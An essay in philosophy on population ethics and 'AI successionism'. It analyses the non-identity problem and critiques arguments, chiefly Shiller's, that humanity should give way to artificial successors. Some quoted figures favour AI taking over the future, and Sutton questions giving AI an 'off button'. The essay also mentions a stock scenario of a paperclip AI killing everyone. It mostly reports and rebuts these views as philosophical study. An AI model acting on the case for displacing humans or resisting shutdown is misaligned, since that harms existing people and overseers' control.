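# The Population Ethics of Futures Without Existing People

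## What does it mean for a future to leave out everyone now alive?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies choices affecting who will live, how many will live and how well their lives will go. Its standard examples concern having children, or policies whose effects last for centuries. Some philosophers consider a more drastic case: a future in which successors of another kind, whose lives go better, have replaced everyone now alive and perhaps the human species. They disagree about whether such a future could be good and about whether, given what is owed to people who already exist, anyone could be justified in bringing it about.

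Suppose that in the year 2400 an artificial civilisation fills the solar system. Its members are computer programs that do science, write music, keep up friendships and are mostly glad to be alive. No human has lived among them for two hundred years. A visitor would find much to admire, but could not tell from what they saw alone whether this future was a success.

First, the programs must have experiences. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, the philosopher Torres (2023) imagines a world that matches ours in every outward detail, except that nobody in it feels anything. Most of the futurists Torres criticises would call that world worthless, and would say the same of a civilisation of unconscious machines. The visitor would also want to know what happened to the human beings and what the solar system would otherwise have held, since a good future can still be worse than the one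 it replaced.

A distant human future would also leave out everyone now alive. Unless medicine extends lives extraordinarily, everyone alive today will be dead by 2400, even if human civilisation is thriving then. Anything troubling about the artificial future must therefore lie in how people came to be absent or in who came after them.

### Four ways of being left out

The most violent way to leave out everyone now alive is to kill them. Torres gives the stock example of an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which destroys everyone because human bodies contain atoms it can use. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) considers a painless case, in which a machine kills everyone instantly and without warning. Anyone who thinks death harms the person who dies will still call that very bad.

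People might instead die at the ordinary time and have no human descendants. For example, engineers might build a population of intelligent machines, after which the human species dwindles until nobody remains. In another of Torres's scenarios, a machine persuades everyone that having children is wrong, and the species dies out over 120 years. *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit 2017) starts with a case in which a discovery lets people live for a thousand years but leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die, though nobody's life has been cut short.

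Human beings could also survive but count for very little. Torres imagines a world run by posthumans, beings whose capacities far exceed the human range, who keep the remaining "legacy humans" in pens like sheep or in their homes like dogs. Perhaps nobody dies early in this world, but the humans own and decide almost nothing, and nearly all the good in it goes to the posthumans.

Finally, people might turn into something else. Two different scenarios fit this description, and they are often conflated. In the first, parents genetically engineer their children, a posthuman species appears within a generation or two, and the last members of *Homo sapiens* die out. People alive now may still live and die as human beings, and only their descendants differ. In the second, technicians "upload" a living person by copying her mind from brain to computer. The change then happens to someone alive now,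 and philosophers dispute whether she survives it or merely leaves a copy behind.

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Killing, childlessness and transformation can all lead to a world without *Homo sapiens*. So someone who objects to extinction by killing but not by childlessness is objecting to something about the process, unless the two cases also differ in what successors they leave.

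### Replacing persons and replacing a species

Replacement here means ending some lives, or a species, and bringing other lives into being instead. Either kind of replacement can happen without the other. Ordinarily, new people take the place of old ones and the species continues. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, compares this to a forest outlasting its trees, and notes that some writers think humanity would stay the same even if a different person replaced each of us. In Parfit's thousand-year story, the species ends but no person's life is any shorter for it. Someone who cares only about persons may find nothing to regret in that story, while a massacre that leaves enough survivors to rebuild may give little cause for regret to someone who cares only about the species.

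Torres names several ways a species can end. *Terminal extinction* happens when *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, and *final extinction* happens when it also leaves no successors. The civilisation of 2400 involves terminal extinction without final extinction. The paperclip disaster does too, since the AI that kills everyone is itself a successor. Torres adds a third term, *normative extinction*, for cases like this, in which successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

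The phrase "human extinction" blurs these distinctions because many writers use "human" broadly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. Torres points out that, on this definition, a superintelligent machine could kill everybody and take over the planet without "human extinction" having occurred. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, warns against fixating on the species, since evolution into a new one would be no cause for concern in itself. Finneron-Burns defines humanity much more narrowly, as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so on her definition it ends if machines take over, even if they can do everything that humans do.

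Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, imagines billions of emulated minds, descended from scans of human brains, each with a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. Mogensen thinks whether they count as human depends on why one wanted humanity to survive. Someone who wants to conserve what already exists will look for likeness to people today, while someone who cares more about the values that govern the future may accept very alien descendants, so long as they became alien for the right reasons.

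### Welfare, and whose it is

Welfare is how well someone's life goes for that person, and lifetime welfare is how well the whole life goes for them. A woman who dies painlessly at forty, missing forty more good years, has lower lifetime welfare than if she had lived those years, although no moment of her actual life was any worse. These notions apply to every being with moral status, which Mogensen roughly defines as mattering morally in its own right or having interests that do.

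Philosophers often measure lifetime welfare on a scale where zero is a neutral life, one neither good nor bad for the person living it. Never existing is different from living a neutral life. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* uses tables of imagined populations in which good lives get positive numbers and bad lives get negative ones. The tables mark a person who does not exist with the symbol Ω rather than zero.

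Existing people are those alive when the choice is made. Future people are those who will live later. Merely possible people never live, but would have lived if someone had chosen differently. Which people are merely possible depends on what happens. If the artificial civilisation comes about, its members are actual, and the humans who would otherwise have lived in 2400 are merely possible.

### Better outcomes and permissible acts

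An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. *Population axiology* (Greaves, 2017) defines a population axiology as one that compares outcomes that may differ in the number and identity of the people who ever live. The outcomes Mogensen compares are possible worlds, each roughly a complete history of everything, that share our past and diverge from some point onward. If a massacre took place on the way to the civilisation of 2400, it is part of that outcome and counts in the comparison.

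Whether an act is permissible is a separate question from whether its outcome is better. Mogensen assumes that the value of outcomes has some bearing on what people ought to do, but allows that other things may matter too. An act may be permissible even when an alternative would have a better outcome. It would be better if a comfortable person gave away a fairly small sum that would save a distant child's life, yet Parfit writes that most people do not think it wrong to keep the money. An act may also be wrong even though it has the better outcome. Many moralists accept deontological constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person even when doing it would have better results. Someone who accepts them can agree that the artificial civilisation would be the better outcome and still condemn whoever killed the human race to bring it about.

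The debate involves two rival views about outcomes. On one of them, the *total view*, an outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of welfare, whoever has it. Ten lives at a welfare of 50 are as good as a hundred lives at 5, and adding a good life makes an outcome better, other things being equal. The introductory text *Population Ethics* explains that how much better depends on how far the new life is above a neutral one. The total view only ranks outcomes. Total utilitarianism, as Thornley states it, adds the rule that bringing about a population is permissible only if no other available population has greater value.

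On a *person-affecting view*, a choice's effects on welfare matter only if they make particular people better or worse off. In the narrow form, only people who will exist whatever we choose count, so the happiness of an additional person gives no reason to create that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". Parfit states the underlying idea as two principles, that an outcome cannot be worse if it would be worse for no one, and that an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one. One can accept either principle without the other.

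### The non-identity problem

Some choices that seem to be about how well people will live also determine which people will exist. Parfit imagines a woman called Clare. If she conceives a child now, the child will have a disease that has no early effects but kills at forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a child without the disease who will live to eighty. Most people believe Clare ought to wait. It seems natural to say this is because conceiving now would be worse for her child.

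But there are two possible children. A different egg and sperm would make a different person, so the child Clare conceives now, who gets forty years well worth living, would never have existed had she waited. Parfit observes that the words "her child" obscure this difference because they can refer to whichever child she has. Her choice seems to make things worse while being worse for nobody, which is the *non-identity problem*.

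On the total view, waiting is better because the longer life presumably contains more welfare. The narrow person-affecting view gives no such reason to wait, because each child's existence depends on what Clare chooses. Parfit argues that it doesn't help to say that Clare violates the child's rights either. He compares her with Sarah, who could only have children with the same disease, who would also die at forty. Most people think that Sarah may have a child. Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, so if only Clare does wrong, it must be because she could easily have had a different child with a longer life.

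Parfit holds the *No Difference View*, on which it makes no moral difference whether the bad effects of an act are worse for anyone in particular. On *two-tier views*, there is some reason to avoid bad effects that are worse for no one in particular, but a weaker one than if they made particular people worse off. According to Parfit, David Boonin believes that choices like Clare's can make things go much worse without being wrong.

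The problem extends beyond families to public policy. Conception is so sensitive to timing that even a split-second delay would probably produce a different person, and any large policy changes the daily lives of millions of future parents. Parfit imagines a community that chooses a cheap energy policy that worsens global warming. Centuries later, floods and heat waves kill many people. None of those victims would ever have lived under the costlier policy, so the community's choice has made none of them worse off.

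### Same numbers and different numbers

Clare will have one child whatever she decides, and her decision affects only which child it is. This is a *same-number* choice. Sarah must decide whether there will be a child at all, which is a *different-number* choice. Parfit thinks different-number choices raise the hardest questions, because they force us to ask whether it is better in itself for more people with lives worth living to exist. We don't need to answer that question to say that Clare should wait. He contrasts both women with Ruth, who is already pregnant and can take a painless treatment that would let her child live to eighty instead of forty. The same child exists either way, so refusing the treatment would plainly be worse for that child.

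A choice between a human future and an artificial one would almost certainly be a different-number choice. Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that humanity could produce another 500 trillion people on Earth if it lasted ten million years with a fixed population and 100-year lifetimes. Those figures imply about five billion people alive at any time. Writers who imagine digital people living inside planet-sized computers estimate 10<sup>58</sup> people or more.

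Existing people, however, appear on both sides of that comparison, because no choice made now can undo their births. The choice can change how long and how well they live, and in this respect they are like Ruth's child. The successors are like Sarah's child, since the choice determines whether they live at all.

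## Who has argued for a future without present humans?

Writers who look forward to a world of artificial or posthuman successors usually say much more about the successors than about the people alive before them. Some expect humanity to fade away over generations, some want people to become the successors, and several never explain what would happen to the people already alive. They disagree about what would make the change good. Journalists now use the label *AI successionism* for one of these views, that humanity should hand the world to artificial intelligence even if humans then die out.

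### Machines as our children

The roboticist Hans Moravec was already defending such a future in the 1980s. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him announcing that "this is the end", because our genes have "finally outsmarted themselves". He argues that after four billion years of competition, they have produced a species that builds its own replacements. Moravec welcomes this, since "the children of our minds" will flourish. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he describes a gentle transition without killing, in which the machines work for us for a while, then leave to seek their fortunes, and we fade away like elderly parents. He also describes a robot surgeon that moves a patient's mind into a machine piece by piece, so some human beings might join their mechanical children.

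Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in a 1994 *Scientific American* article that robots would inherit the Earth, but that they would be our children. He expected people to replace worn-out parts of their bodies, and eventually of their brains, with better machinery. The successors he imagined would therefore include some of us, and he hoped they would live longer and think better than we do.

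The comparison with children supports, at most, a slow handover in which everyone now alive gets to finish their life. It makes replacement sound familiar because every generation gives way to the next, but parents who accept that their children will outlive them have not agreed to die early or to be the last of their kind.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award in 2025, takes the comparison further. He told the journalist David A. Price that AIs differ from our other inventions because they resemble children, and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts Price's essay, Price then asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton replied that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA. This hardly answers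 the question, because people's objections to being killed don't usually depend on their DNA being sacred. A parent who wouldn't want an off button may also still call the police on a violent son.

Sutton has also argued, as quoted in Truthdig, that succession to AI is inevitable and that we should not resist it, even though the machines may "displace us from existence". He does not call for anyone to bring about this displacement by force. But inevitability is a poor reason to welcome something, since everyone's death is inevitable too and doctors are right to postpone it.

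Other advocates appeal to the direction of cosmic history. In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. Verdon describes it as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems, and has written that e/acc has no particular allegiance to "the biological substrate", as the journalist Sigal Samuel reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). On this view, our successors could be anything intelligent, and what happens to existing people is given little weight. Even if the universe had such a drive, we would need a further reason to help it along. Samuel lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the technologists who have "come on board", but her evidence is a post in which Altman told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me", which reads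 more like a joke between competitors than support for human extinction.

### Morally better machines

In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University, argues that humans ought to build intelligent machines and then go extinct, for the good of everything else alive. People, he says, are causing a mass extinction of other species, and they rape, cheat and murder one another. He traces much of this behaviour to evolution. When a male langur, a kind of monkey, takes over a troop, he kills the infants his predecessor fathered, and Dietrich thinks a similar inheritance helps to explain why children with stepfathers run a higher risk of abuse. If bad behaviour is evolved in this way, he argues, education will either fail or require draconian measures. He thinks machines could have our art, our science and our better moral qualities without the evolved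 urges.

Dietrich heads this part of the essay "A Modest Proposal", after Jonathan Swift's satire about eating babies, but he defends the idea at length and has evidently been answering objections to it for years. He wants successors who behave morally better than we do, whether or not they are happier. He never explains how humanity would come to an end. One of the moral truths he would build into the machines is that harming another being is normally wrong, so he can hardly be imagining a massacre. He also hopes we could "bow out with some dignity", which sounds more like a last generation choosing not to have children.

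Dietrich needs a reason why flawed humans could not stay and share the planet with the good machines they build. Even if violence is an evolved tendency, it can still respond to circumstances. Murder rates differ enormously between countries and between centuries, and human genes have not changed enough to explain that. And if the machines were as wise and capable as Dietrich hopes, they could presumably protect wildlife and restrain violent people while other humans stayed.

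Dietrich mostly addresses a different objection, that the machines would lead dull lives. They would inherit a finished scientific worldview from us without ever having believed that thunder was a god, so they might feel none of the wonder that leads people to art and science. He calls this Weinberg's Problem, after the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that the universe seems more pointless the better we understand it. Dietrich replies that the machines would still face philosophical problems, including the puzzle of their own consciousness, and that "such wondering can turn to wonder". If he is right, the machines' lives would be richer, but that would not give humans a reason to leave.

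The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö is a hedonistic utilitarian, meaning he thinks we should bring about the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain. He accepts that humans should give way to happier beings of any kind if such beings could take their place. The total view supports this replacement whenever it would increase the sum of welfare. But it also implies that people should stay if there is room for both them and the newcomers, because their happiness adds to the sum as well. Derek Shiller has since developed a fuller argument for replacement, and Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça have asked what the successors would need to be like.

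### The Worthy Successor meetings

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur and AI market researcher, has brought people with such views together in person. He also hosts a podcast, The Trajectory. The notes to its *Joscha Bach* episode describe the "Worthy Successor" series as a search for the posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Faggella thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create a mind so powerful and wise that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life.

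About 100 guests attended Faggella's first Worthy Successor symposium at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco in June 2025, according to a *Wired* report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. In a LinkedIn post that Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* quotes, he boasted of founders whose companies were worth up to $5 billion. He told *Wired* that people at the big laboratories know that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at almost any mental task, is "likely to end humanity", but that their incentives keep them from talking about it.

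The New York meeting took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, and Samuel attended it for Vox. Faggella compared consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value, to a flame, and humanity to a torch that happens to be carrying it. If AI could carry the flame further, and have kinds of bliss we cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The comparison supports his case less than it seems to, since lighting a second torch does not put out the first. His definition of a worthy successor also concerns only who steers the future. A world in which people lived on contentedly under such a mind would satisfy it, though Faggella himself doubts that things would go that way.

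Faggella's guests did not all agree on what should happen to humans. Over drinks after the meeting, a biologist told Samuel that humans should merge with AI and then let it direct its own evolution, though only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the meeting that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella replied that most people in the room disagreed with Carson.

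Samuel concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view", partly because staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the meeting. Their attendance shows that people in the industry are curious about successionism, but not how many of them agree with it. Nobody at the meeting was speaking for an employer.

The essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation for the view's appeal. People who build a technology they think might be catastrophic feel an uncomfortable tension, which draws them to any story in which the future is good and they are its heroes. Successionism is one such story. Another, which the essay describes as more common, is that it is better for the good guys to build AI first. This tension may well explain why successionism spreads among engineers, but people can believe something true for self-serving reasons, so the arguments for it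 still need answering.

### Musk's bootloader

In early October 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, loads the operating system and hands over control. Arena's *The Silicon Man* quotes an August 2014 post in which Musk hoped that we were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence, and added that this unfortunately looked more probable. In April 2025 he repeated the idea without saying whether he thought it was bad.

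Many readers took Musk's new post as a confession. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects several reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally revealed his real views. Dean Ball of OpenAI read the post as saying that we are building a successor species. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) interpreted it as a hope that AI would trample us on its way to colonising the universe. The magazine asked Musk's company xAI whether successionism was its policy and got no immediate reply. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described the post more mildly, as a new version of an old warning from someone who still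 worried about AI safety.

The context makes the post harder to interpret. President Trump had issued an executive order renaming AI "super intelligence", and indy100's *Elon Musk just made the most predictable move possible to please Trump* reports that Musk had adopted the new name. He wrote the bootloader sentence above another user's remark that he had been calling it "SI" since 2014, so the post was a quip in a conversation about what to call AI. Musk did not say that people should die or what would become of them, and one can hope that AI reaches the stars while people go on living on Earth. But he was now describing how a bootloader might succeed, a clear change in tone from 2014, when he hoped humanity would turn out to be more than one.

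Musk's later remarks fit badly with a wish to see humans replaced. In an interview with *Tablet* magazine, which Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) summarises, he suggested that humans could serve as a safeguard against a hostile superintelligence, which they could do only if they still existed. He also wanted AI to have the American values of freedom of thought and action. Musk seems to believe that spreading superintelligence would be an achievement for humanity, but he has left it unclear whether humanity would have to survive for it to count.

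### Displacement or transformation

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks the attention to successionism hides something more widespread, and distinguishes two hopes that people in Silicon Valley hold about posthumans. Successionists want engineers to build autonomous minds from scratch, which would displace us as an invasive species displaces an island's animals. Many others want posthumans who are transformed versions of *us*. They hope AI will let them merge with machines or upload their minds, and successionism may horrify them. Torres calls both camps "pro-extinctionist" and expects them to argue publicly about which kind of extinction is best.

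Existing people have much more to gain from being transformed than from being replaced. If uploading preserves the person, someone alive now could become posthuman and gain enormously from it, so even a person-affecting view might favour the change for her sake. She would not get this benefit from artificial minds that simply displaced her. Transformation still leaves the question of people who refuse it, can't afford it, or would be left off the list by the biologist in New York.

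Torres therefore draws a further distinction between the *coexistence view*, that posthumans should come into being and ordinary humans should live on beside them, and the *replacement view*, that posthumans should then take our place. Torres grants that someone can consistently hold the coexistence view, but thinks the distinction makes little practical difference because coexistence would soon turn into replacement.

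Some of the people Torres calls pro-extinctionists have said much less than that label implies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in the passage Torres quotes that rapid medical progress might let us modify human biology radically, and that digital minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". He presents these as possibilities and warns of risks. Torres adds the claim that transcendence is the ultimate goal, and concedes that Amodei would probably never publicly call for our species to die out. According to Torres, Altman thinks "we" can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, which leaves open what he would want for people who did not merge. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in the quoted passage against banning smarter-than-human AI forever, a position compatible with wanting everyone now alive to have a long life.

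Torres has a stronger case about the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once wondered aloud whether we are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. By Torres's account, Yudkowsky has also likened continuing to have biological humans in a posthuman world to deliberately having a disabled child. The comparison is offensive, as Torres points out, and it suggests that Yudkowsky would not mourn the species. But it concerns which children to have, and someone could accept it and still think that killing a single existing person would be monstrous.

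### Would coexistence turn into replacement?

Torres argues that if posthumans ran the world, humans would no longer matter to science, technology, the economy or politics. Humans would still use finite land, energy and materials, which the posthumans could put to what they considered better use. Torres asks why anyone would expect humans to last more than a brief moment once they were both useless and in the way.

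Part of this argument is convincing. People who promise coexistence should explain what would ensure the promise was kept once one side had all the power, since an agreement is worth little to a party that can't enforce it. Dietrich's figures on extinction suggest that humans have not reliably protected weaker species.

But becoming useless would be fatal to humans only if those in power kept others around solely for their usefulness. People look after elderly relatives who will never work again, and set aside land for animals that earn them nothing. Those who hold the coexistence view hope that posthumans will have similar concerns. In the "AI 2040" plan, for example, which Torres discusses and rejects, people hand power to AIs because they judge them virtuous, and the AIs then build a utopia for them. Perhaps nobody knows how to make such AIs. But Torres argues that humans would die out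 once posthumans took charge, and this conclusion depends on the assumption that posthumans would not care about us. That assumption is even less plausible for posthumans who had once been human, since they might have unmodified parents and friends.

The point about resources is also weaker than it sounds. Many of these writers imagine posthumans powered by Dyson swarms, vast fleets of solar collectors around a star. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so such a civilisation would give up almost nothing by leaving us the planet. A machine with no concern for us might take even that, like the paperclip maker that would use the atoms in our bodies. Human survival would then depend much more on whether the posthumans care about us than on how scarce resources are.

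Even if coexistence is as unstable as Torres believes, its supporters would be wrong about what will happen. They would not want human extinction, any more than someone who backs a doomed peace treaty wants war. Torres also moves quickly from the species dying out to posthumans getting rid of us. Unmodified humans might dwindle over centuries because most of their children chose to become something else, and replacement could then be complete without shortening anyone's life.

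## What is the argument that humanity ought to replace itself?

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that humanity ought to make way for artificial successors deliberately, whereas most enthusiasts for such successors only predict them or hope for them. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) appeals to beneficence, the part of morality that concerns doing good to others. He thinks that people who care about future generations at all already accept most of the argument's assumptions, and he finds "something selfish" in the fear that intelligent machines might end our species.

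### The argument and its limits

Shiller writes in continuous prose, but his argument has roughly these steps:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant trait we choose, including consciousness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out the frailties and vices that make human lives worse.
3. So we will be able to create beings whose lives go much better than ours.
4. Resources are limited, and the land, energy and effort that keep human beings alive would do more good if we spent them on these successors.
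5. Our species could die out gradually and in comfort, so making way for successors would cost us comparatively little.
6. If we can make future generations much better off at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we ought to, even when our choice decides who those generations will be.
7. Therefore, once such successors are possible, we should bring about our own extinction and devote our resources to them.

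Shiller calls the sixth step the *Future Beneficence Principle* and the conclusion the *Artificial Replacement Thesis*. He says that we should "engineer the extinction of the human race", but he does not want anyone to force the change on existing people, and nobody would have to commit suicide. Humanity would end because people had artificial children instead of biological ones, or because each generation was much smaller than the one before.

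Shiller accepts that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave people free to have biological children. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* reports a much harsher view, that having human babies is "fundamentally unethical" because the AI of the future matters more. Shiller does not claim that we are strictly obliged to replace ourselves, but he thinks that doing so would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

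### Could designers make better lives?

Shiller mostly assumes that we will be able to build the successors he describes. He argues briefly in a footnote that neurons seem to control everything we do and engineers are getting better at imitating them, so an artificial brain with the right structure should act as we do. He admits that people can still debate whether it would feel anything. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, agree that some possible AIs would not differ from us in any morally relevant way. But such AIs could be possible without anyone knowing how to make them, and Shiller's argument requires successors that we can actually make.

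Shiller also assumes that designers could leave out our worst traits. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. We therefore age and fall ill, want things we cannot have, act against our own interests and treat each other cruelly. Shiller sees no reason why every intelligent being must be like this. But some of our faults may be hard to separate from our virtues. A creature that loves particular people will probably favour them over strangers, and will grieve when they die.

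Shiller considers the objection that a life without flaws would be shallow, since we value achievements partly because they were hard and we might have failed. He grants that this may be true, but doubts that human beings happen to have just the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that becoming solvent later will mean more to them. And if some flaws do improve a life, designers could include them, such as a limited lifespan or a run of failed romances.

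This is a good answer to anyone who thinks our mixture of flaws is ideal. But the designers would have to give creatures flaws on purpose, whereas nobody chose ours. A creature given a gambling problem might reasonably resent its designer, even if the designer could show that the problem made its life richer.

Another objection is that we could improve ourselves instead. Shiller replies that human bodies were not made for easy repair, and that our traits depend on such complicated interactions between genes and environment that removing one fault may cause another. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, adds that experiments on human beings can hurt them, and that a descendant with enough enhancements would in effect be artificial. These are reasons to expect artificial minds to be easier to perfect than human ones, but not reasons to stop having human children. Creating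 minds that can't get cancer also wouldn't help the people who already have it.

Shiller's final answer is that even perfect humans would need food and a lot of space, while artificial creatures might need far less. So his case for extinction, unlike his case for building successors, depends on scarcity. It would be much weaker if the successors got their energy from Dyson swarms.

### From not harming the future to improving it

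Shiller supports the Future Beneficence Principle by comparing it with the *Future Nonmaleficence Principle*, which few people would reject. Under this second principle, we should not make ourselves better off if doing so harms future generations far more than it benefits us, even if our choice also affects who will live. The last clause is meant to stop polluters from using the non-identity problem as an excuse.

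Shiller then argues that anyone who accepts this principle will struggle to reject a second one, that we should also improve the future. He is suspicious of the objection that polluting makes the future worse, while declining to improve it only allows it to be worse than it could have been. This objection relies on the distinction between doing and allowing, which he thinks is appealing because of a different distinction, between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. That second distinction doesn't help here because neither principle mentions intentions.

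He also doesn't think it helps to distinguish lowering people's welfare from failing to raise it. Suppose one policy would lead to a population with a welfare of 50 each, and another to an equally large population of different people with a welfare of 80 each. Neither policy raises or lowers anyone's welfare. A rule against lowering future people's welfare can therefore only mean that we should not choose the first policy over the second, which is the same thing a duty to improve the future would require.

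This is persuasive when, as in Clare's case, someone will exist whatever we do. But people may object to pollution because of what happens to its victims, not only because a happier population could have existed instead. According to an abstract on the philosophy archive PhilArchive, Jonathan Bennett thinks it is wrong to create a miserable person because an actual person will then be miserable. Someone who drowns in a flood is also an actual person, but successors we never build will not exist to miss anything.

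Shiller could reply that future human beings with arthritis and cancer will be just as real as the flood victims. That is true, and it may be a reason to have fewer human children. But the reason would be just as strong if we put nothing in their place, so it does not show that we ought to create happy machines.

Shiller also argues that a policy's good effects on the distant future must carry some weight. Nearly every large policy will have both good and bad effects on the distant future, and if only the bad ones counted, we could hardly do anything. But the good effects might have enough weight to excuse the bad effects of the same policy without obliging anyone to make sacrifices to bring them about. Similarly, the benefits of an operation can justify the pain it causes without obliging a surgeon to give up her evenings to operate on everyone who would benefit.

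Someone might also argue that we must not make the future worse than it was already going to be, but need not make it better. Shiller answers that when we consider replacement, there may be no course the future was already going to take, because so much depends on what we decide. Yet people will go on having children without any plan, whereas replacement would take a deliberate effort over several generations. It seems natural to treat the human future as the default, though it is much harder to say why a default should matter morally.

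### Which child, and which kind of being?

Shiller also appeals to the *Principle of Procreative Beneficence*, which the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed in 2001 when writing about genetic testing. Savulescu thought that people choosing among the children they could have should pick the one they expect to have the best life, or at least as good a life as any of the others. Shiller extends the principle to artificial children, and argues that if their lives would be better, we should create them instead of reproducing naturally. He considers it morally irrelevant that they would be made of silicon.

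He thinks Savulescu's principle could support most of his argument. He prefers his own principle because it covers all later generations as well as the next one. If we could create a perpetual utopia, its benefits would keep accumulating, so our reason to create it would be stronger.

Many people reject the principle even for human children. Sparrow (2011) hopes that Savulescu and the philosopher John Harris are wrong to think we have an obligation to enhance future human beings, and he likens their idea to earlier eugenics in his title, *A Not-So-New Eugenics*. But someone who accepts the principle for embryos can still refuse to extend it to machines.

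The version that Savulescu later published with Guy Kahane concerns "couples who decide to have a child", according to the abstract on PhilArchive. It helps them choose which child to have. Clare is in this position. But a couple who want a baby and a company that wants to build a mind are not choosing between two candidates for a single place, because both could go ahead.

Shiller points out that future humans and artificial successors would compete for the same limited resources. But Procreative Beneficence was never meant to tell us how to spend resources. Suppose a couple could use their savings to help richer, healthier neighbours have another baby, who would probably have a better life than any child the couple could have. Hardly anyone thinks the principle requires the couple to forgo having a child and pay for the neighbours' instead.

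Savulescu would probably not object to the successors merely because they were not human. Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013) defends the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that belonging to the human species matters morally, and treats Savulescu as his most thorough critic. Even if Savulescu is right about species, though, parents may have reasons unrelated to species for wanting a child of their own rather than their neighbours' baby, since both would be human.

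### How much would it cost us?

Shiller says his argument works only if humanity can die out "in relative comfort". He sees no reason why the last generation would be lonely or in despair, since its members would have each other and their artificial progeny for company.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has given a reason to expect despair. As Danaher explains, Scheffler imagines that all humans become infertile, so everyone alive can expect a life of normal length but nobody will come after them. Scheffler thinks this would take away much of the value of people's lives, because so much of what we do, from medical research to art, depends on later people being able to use or enjoy it.

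Danaher thinks that artificial offspring could solve this problem, as long as they shared our values and carried on our projects. He asks us to imagine that the next generation will consist entirely of beings like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and that a catastrophe will destroy them thirty days after we die. He expects us to be about as dismayed as we would be if the victims were human, and concludes that we could be equally invested in an artificial future. Perhaps we would be, but people can be horrified by the death of a friend's child without thinking that the child could have replaced their own.

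Danaher's solution also limits how different the successors can be. He wants their abilities to be within or slightly beyond the normal human range, because very different beings might stop caring about what we care about. Shiller wants the successors to have much better lives than ours. If the best possible lives turned out to be strange, the successors who would benefit most from replacement might be the least comforting to the people making way for them. Danaher does not ask us to take that risk, since he is happy for human and artificial generations to continue side by side.

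Some philosophers who see nothing wrong with the absence of future people still think the feelings of the last humans would matter. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) takes a contractualist approach, which holds roughly that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that, on this approach, the loss of future lives and of civilisation cannot make extinction wrong, but the suffering, early death and psychological trauma of existing people can. Many people want children or grandchildren more than almost anything else, so extinction could be comfortable only if they lost this wish or artificial children satisfied it.

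The word "comparatively" is also a problem. Almost any sacrifice looks small compared with a utopia that lasts forever, even a thoroughly miserable last century for humanity. Shiller's requirement that people be comfortable makes more sense if there is also a limit on what we can ask of them, however much others would benefit, but the Future Beneficence Principle doesn't mention one.

People would sacrifice least if everyone gladly chose to have artificial children. But Shiller would let anyone who disagrees keep having biological children, and even a fairly small community of such people could keep the species going indefinitely. To "engineer" extinction while respecting their freedom, we would have to persuade practically everyone, and then their children and grandchildren too.

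### Would the world be poorer without us?

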